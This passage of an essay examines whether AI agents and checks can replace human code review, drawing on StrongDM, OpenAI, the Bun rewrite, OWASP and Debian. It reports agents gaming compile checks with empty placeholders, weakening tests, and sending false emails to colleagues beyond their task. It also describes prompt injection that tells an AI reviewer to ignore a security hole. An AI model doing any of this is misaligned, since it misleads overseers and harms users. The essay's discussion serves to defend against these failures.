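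A language model helps judge the results. The team measures what it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A high percentage can hide a rare but very harmful failure, so for security software the failed runs matter more than the percentage.

StrongDM's product depends on other companies' services, including Slack and the login service Okta. Agents built copies of these services so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or damaging a real account. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) quotes one of the builders, who says they kept the copies accurate by requiring each one to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. This gave them a standard that StrongDM's agents hadn't written. If a copy is still wrong, code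 that fits it will pass every scenario and then fail with real customers.

Willison, a programmer who saw the system in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team. He is less impressed by the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. The design is plausible, but McCarthy gives no figures for escaped defects or incidents to show how well it works.

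### OpenAI: a product with no handwritten code

A team at OpenAI built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, says coding agents produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team grew to seven. People may review the agents' changes but don't have to.

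The three engineers could not have read all the code anyway. At 200 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, and three people working full time for five months have only about 2,600.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until all of them approve. It can also start the application, click through it, and read its logs to see whether a fix worked. Automated checks enforce rules about the program's structure, including which parts may depend on which. Few checks can hold up a merge, because the team thinks that waiting is worse than correcting mistakes afterwards. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produced code slowly.

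The policy also suits the product's users, who were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers. A mistake can be corrected later with little harm if it annoys a colleague, but not if it leaks a customer's password.

Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their standards and had agents look for violations and submit fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo gives no defect rates and doesn't know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over several years. He warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment.

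### Bun: comparison with an old program

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and has 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Bun kept having memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his employer benefits from this account.

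Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. Sumner didn't read all the code, but he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a long comment to justify it.

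The main check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript, so it worked on both the old and new versions. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on every platform and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why the old code had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything in the new code. Kelley leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is fair.

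Part of the answer is that the two versions relied on the tests for different things. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, except in passages marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of the new code. The tests had to show that the program still behaved as before, but they could do this only for behaviour they covered. Kelley is therefore right that a translation mistake elsewhere could get through. The reviewing agents offered some protection by comparing the new files with the old ones, but they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

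After the merge, Bun used a staged release, offering the new version to a small group of users through its channel for early testers before releasing it to everyone. In July, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code already contained the new version, so it was running on many computers before Bun's own general release. Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge and fed large amounts of generated input to the parts of Bun that read files. People review the fixes to bugs found that way.

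### What a substitute for review needs

All of these checks compare the code with some statement of what it should do. They work only as well as that statement:

| Project | What checks the code | Where the standard comes from | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | Hidden scenarios run against copies of real services | The scenarios and other companies' software libraries | Situations no scenario covers, and errors in the copies |
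| OpenAI | AI reviewers, tests, structural rules and early users | Engineers' instructions and acceptance criteria | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Bun | The old tests, AI comparison with the old code, and Rust's compiler | The old program | Mistakes in behaviour that the tests don't cover |

Bun had the best standard because the right answer already existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists two other conditions besides the money for AI: extremely thorough tests, and a motivated engineer in charge who knows the code very well. Most changes don't have such a standard. If the shop's owners extend free delivery to orders of exactly 50 dollars, the new program is supposed to give a different answer from the old one, so somebody has to state the new rule correctly.

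Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't. But a proof shows only that a program matches its formal specification. If the specification mistakenly makes delivery free only above 50, instead of from 50, a program that charges for delivery at exactly 50 will pass. Staged release catches only the failures that users notice, so it would have been little use against Heartbleed, which left no visible sign for more than two years.

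Tests that a coding agent writes for its own code are a poor check on it, because the agent may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that such tests give no independent assurance. It recommends that people look closely at any test an agent has deleted or weakened, and write the tests for security-critical code themselves.

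### Who answers for the code

OWASP wants people to do much more than check the tests. It advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to merge it only after a developer has reviewed, understood and approved it, with approval by an AI not counting. Osmani makes a similar argument in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), quoting an old IBM training slogan that a computer can never be held accountable.

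Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for this. Monperrus replies that companies already let automatic tests and security scanners block or allow a release without naming a person responsible for each decision, and that they could govern AI reviewers the same way.

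This argument is about responsibility, and no detection ratio can settle it. A company can make someone answerable for a program without requiring her to read every change, just as a restaurant owner answers for meals she didn't cook, but she needs some way to control the risk. Monperrus's comparison is weakest here, because an ordinary test applies a fixed rule that someone can inspect, while an AI reviewer may approve a change today and reject it tomorrow. If the person approving a change hasn't had time to understand the code, requiring her approval provides someone to blame but doesn't make the software safer.

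### Intent and shared understanding

Reviewers may know things about a program that nobody has written down. Lopopolo says that anything Codex can't see while it works, including chat discussions and people's memories, might as well not exist, so his team writes such knowledge into the codebase. This works when someone realises the knowledge is missing. A colleague who reads the change may remember the checkout page even if nobody thought to document it, but only if she knows that part of the shop.

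The team also needs to understand its own program after the merge. Osmani asks how an engineer called at two in the morning will repair code that even its author can't explain. Greiler, in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, quotes the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who uses the term "cognitive debt" for the growing gap between how a system works and how well its team understands it. Review might keep that gap small. Google's developers did see more files because of review, but nobody has measured how much they understood or how much faster they repaired failures as a result.

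### Deliberate misuse

An attacker can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a comment, name or piece of text in the code, perhaps telling it to ignore a security hole. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. This is a strong reason to have a person review strangers' code before it is merged, and PyTorch lets only its own maintainers use its automatic approval system.

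Human reviewers also miss things. OWASP warns of characters that most editors don't display, and of agents that edit files unrelated to the task while the reviewer concentrates on the requested change. Software can flag both more reliably than a tired reviewer can.

Agents can also cause harm before there is anything to review. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), Boonstra, an engineer at Google, describes asking an agent to create a button. The agent clicked the button to test it, connected to an outdated email agent, and sent false messages to fifty colleagues. Boonstra's remedy was to make agents get permission before using a tool.

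### What open-source projects require

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, voted on its rules for AI in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) offered eight policies, from a ban to permission with few conditions. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and they are responsible for the result. Debian encourages them to disclose that they used AI but doesn't require it. Anyone planning automated changes to many packages should discuss them first, and a person must oversee the process.

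Newman and colleagues cite Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests. Debian's resolution requires less than that, because contributors can satisfy it by reviewing their own agents' work, without anyone else checking it. OWASP's advice doesn't require a second person either, so the developer who instructed the agent can also approve the change.

Debian's voters preferred the winning text to a ban by 287 to 115 (Debian, 2026). The closest rival, which lost by 203 to 148, would also have allowed AI, but with a request that contributors disclose substantial use of it.

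Supporters of the proposed ban objected not only to defects but also to the unclear copyright status of AI output, the strain on volunteer reviewers, and the way AI companies collect training data. They also worried that newcomers who rely on AI wouldn't learn enough to replace experienced members who leave. Better AI reviewers would address the objection about defects and perhaps reduce the strain on volunteers, but they wouldn't resolve the objections about copyright or training data.

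Other projects have refused AI contributions. Loupe, an image viewer for the GNOME desktop, no longer accepts them, and the proposal for Debian's ban drew on a discussion there. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, reports that Oracle has closed at least one project to AI contributions and that one Debian developer resigned over the vote. A project can also turn down a particular change because of its size. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it, though the code wasn't necessarily bad. At 200 lines an hour, the review would have taken 65 hours.

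### Moving the discussion earlier

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks companies have been using review for the wrong jobs. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026), she asks why teams wait until the code is finished before they discuss the design or teach junior colleagues. She would have people plan the work together at a whiteboard, program in pairs, and use automated tests to enforce the important decisions about structure. She doesn't want an AI to imitate the human reviewer, because that would speed up a ritual that may not be needed.

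Laycock was answering Houck, who had disagreed with her on a conference panel. Houck fears that companies that automate review will lose the learning and shared ownership it brings. He blames much of the present overload on old habits, such as large changes and poor descriptions, and wants AI to take over the routine parts so that people can concentrate on judgement. Developers he has studied similarly want AI to catch security problems and point out risky changes, but not to merge code by itself. They would ideally spend about 7 percent of their working time on review, far less than Microsoft's developers now spend.

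Both want people to learn from one another and disagree mainly about when. Laycock has a good argument about design, because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code. But two people who plan a change together may share a misunderstanding, and since both instructed the agent, neither can review its work independently. An hour of pairing also takes an hour of the second person's time, whereas Google's developers used to spend roughly 40 minutes on each change they reviewed. Laycock offers no measurements of whether her approach lets fewer defects through.

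Practice at Microsoft seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change. Interviewees explained that with AI they can quickly build a design and see whether it works. One manager's team now reviews the design document and the code in the same pull request, and he tells them the document matters more.

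### Giving up under load

Greiler, who trains companies in code review, wrote *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, the paper Monperrus relies on, with two co-authors. She does not conclude that teams should drop review, but she describes two ways it now breaks down. In "surrender", reviewers still believe in the practice but can't keep up, so they approve changes without reading them properly or let them through unreviewed. In "exploitation", reviewers feel that the author has skipped checking the code and left that work to them.

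She cites the software company Salesforce, where the amount of code grew by about 30 percent and pull requests regularly passed 1,000 changed lines. Review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with them properly. That is plausible, since large changes should take longer to read, but better tools could also have shortened the time.

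Greiler accepts that a team may deliberately give up human review, provided something else takes over its essential functions, which she lists as independent verification, accountable approval, risk detection, and a shared understanding of the system. Bun's port comes closest to meeting this condition. The old tests provided independent verification, Sumner decided to merge, and the new code kept the old structure, so the team's knowledge of the program remained useful. StrongDM has a serious substitute for verification, but McCarthy doesn't explain how the team maintains its understanding of code that nobody reads. A company that drops review only because the queue has grown too long would replace none of these functions.

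Exploitation needs a different remedy, because more reviewers wouldn't make authors more careful. Osmani suggests that authors state the purpose of every pull request in a sentence or two, show evidence that the code works, say how risky it is and which parts an AI wrote, and name one or two places that need a person's attention. Greiler wants evidence of what the author understood and checked, and warns that an agent-written summary isn't enough. Boonstra's team at Google nevertheless attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, with likely points of failure and a risk assessment. Such a guide may save the reviewer time, but it can't show that the author has read the code.

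### Choosing what people read

Many who want to keep human review, and some who want to end it as a general rule, would have a person review similar kinds of changes. Laycock, who calls this review by exception, would ask another experienced engineer to review a change that alters the basic architecture, crosses a security boundary, could cause widespread damage, or touches an unfamiliar part of a critical system. Osmani would require a human security review for any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or input from untrusted sources. Monperrus's exceptions overlap with both lists.

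Boonstra's team has also stopped arguing about style in disposable code written by agents, and its reviewers concentrate on the architecture instead. A reviewer in another time zone can approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which saves a wait of up to 12 hours. This is sensible if the approval depends only on the tests, but risky if the author keeps editing the code to make them pass, because the reviewer will have approved an earlier version.

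Review by exception depends on someone recognising the exceptions. Meta's risk score and its lists of sensitive files both missed many of the changes that caused incidents. Laycock adds an exception that neither a list nor a score covers: changes the team isn't confident about. Mockus and colleagues' data give some support for trusting those doubts, since engineers at Meta often seem to have sensed which changes were dangerous.
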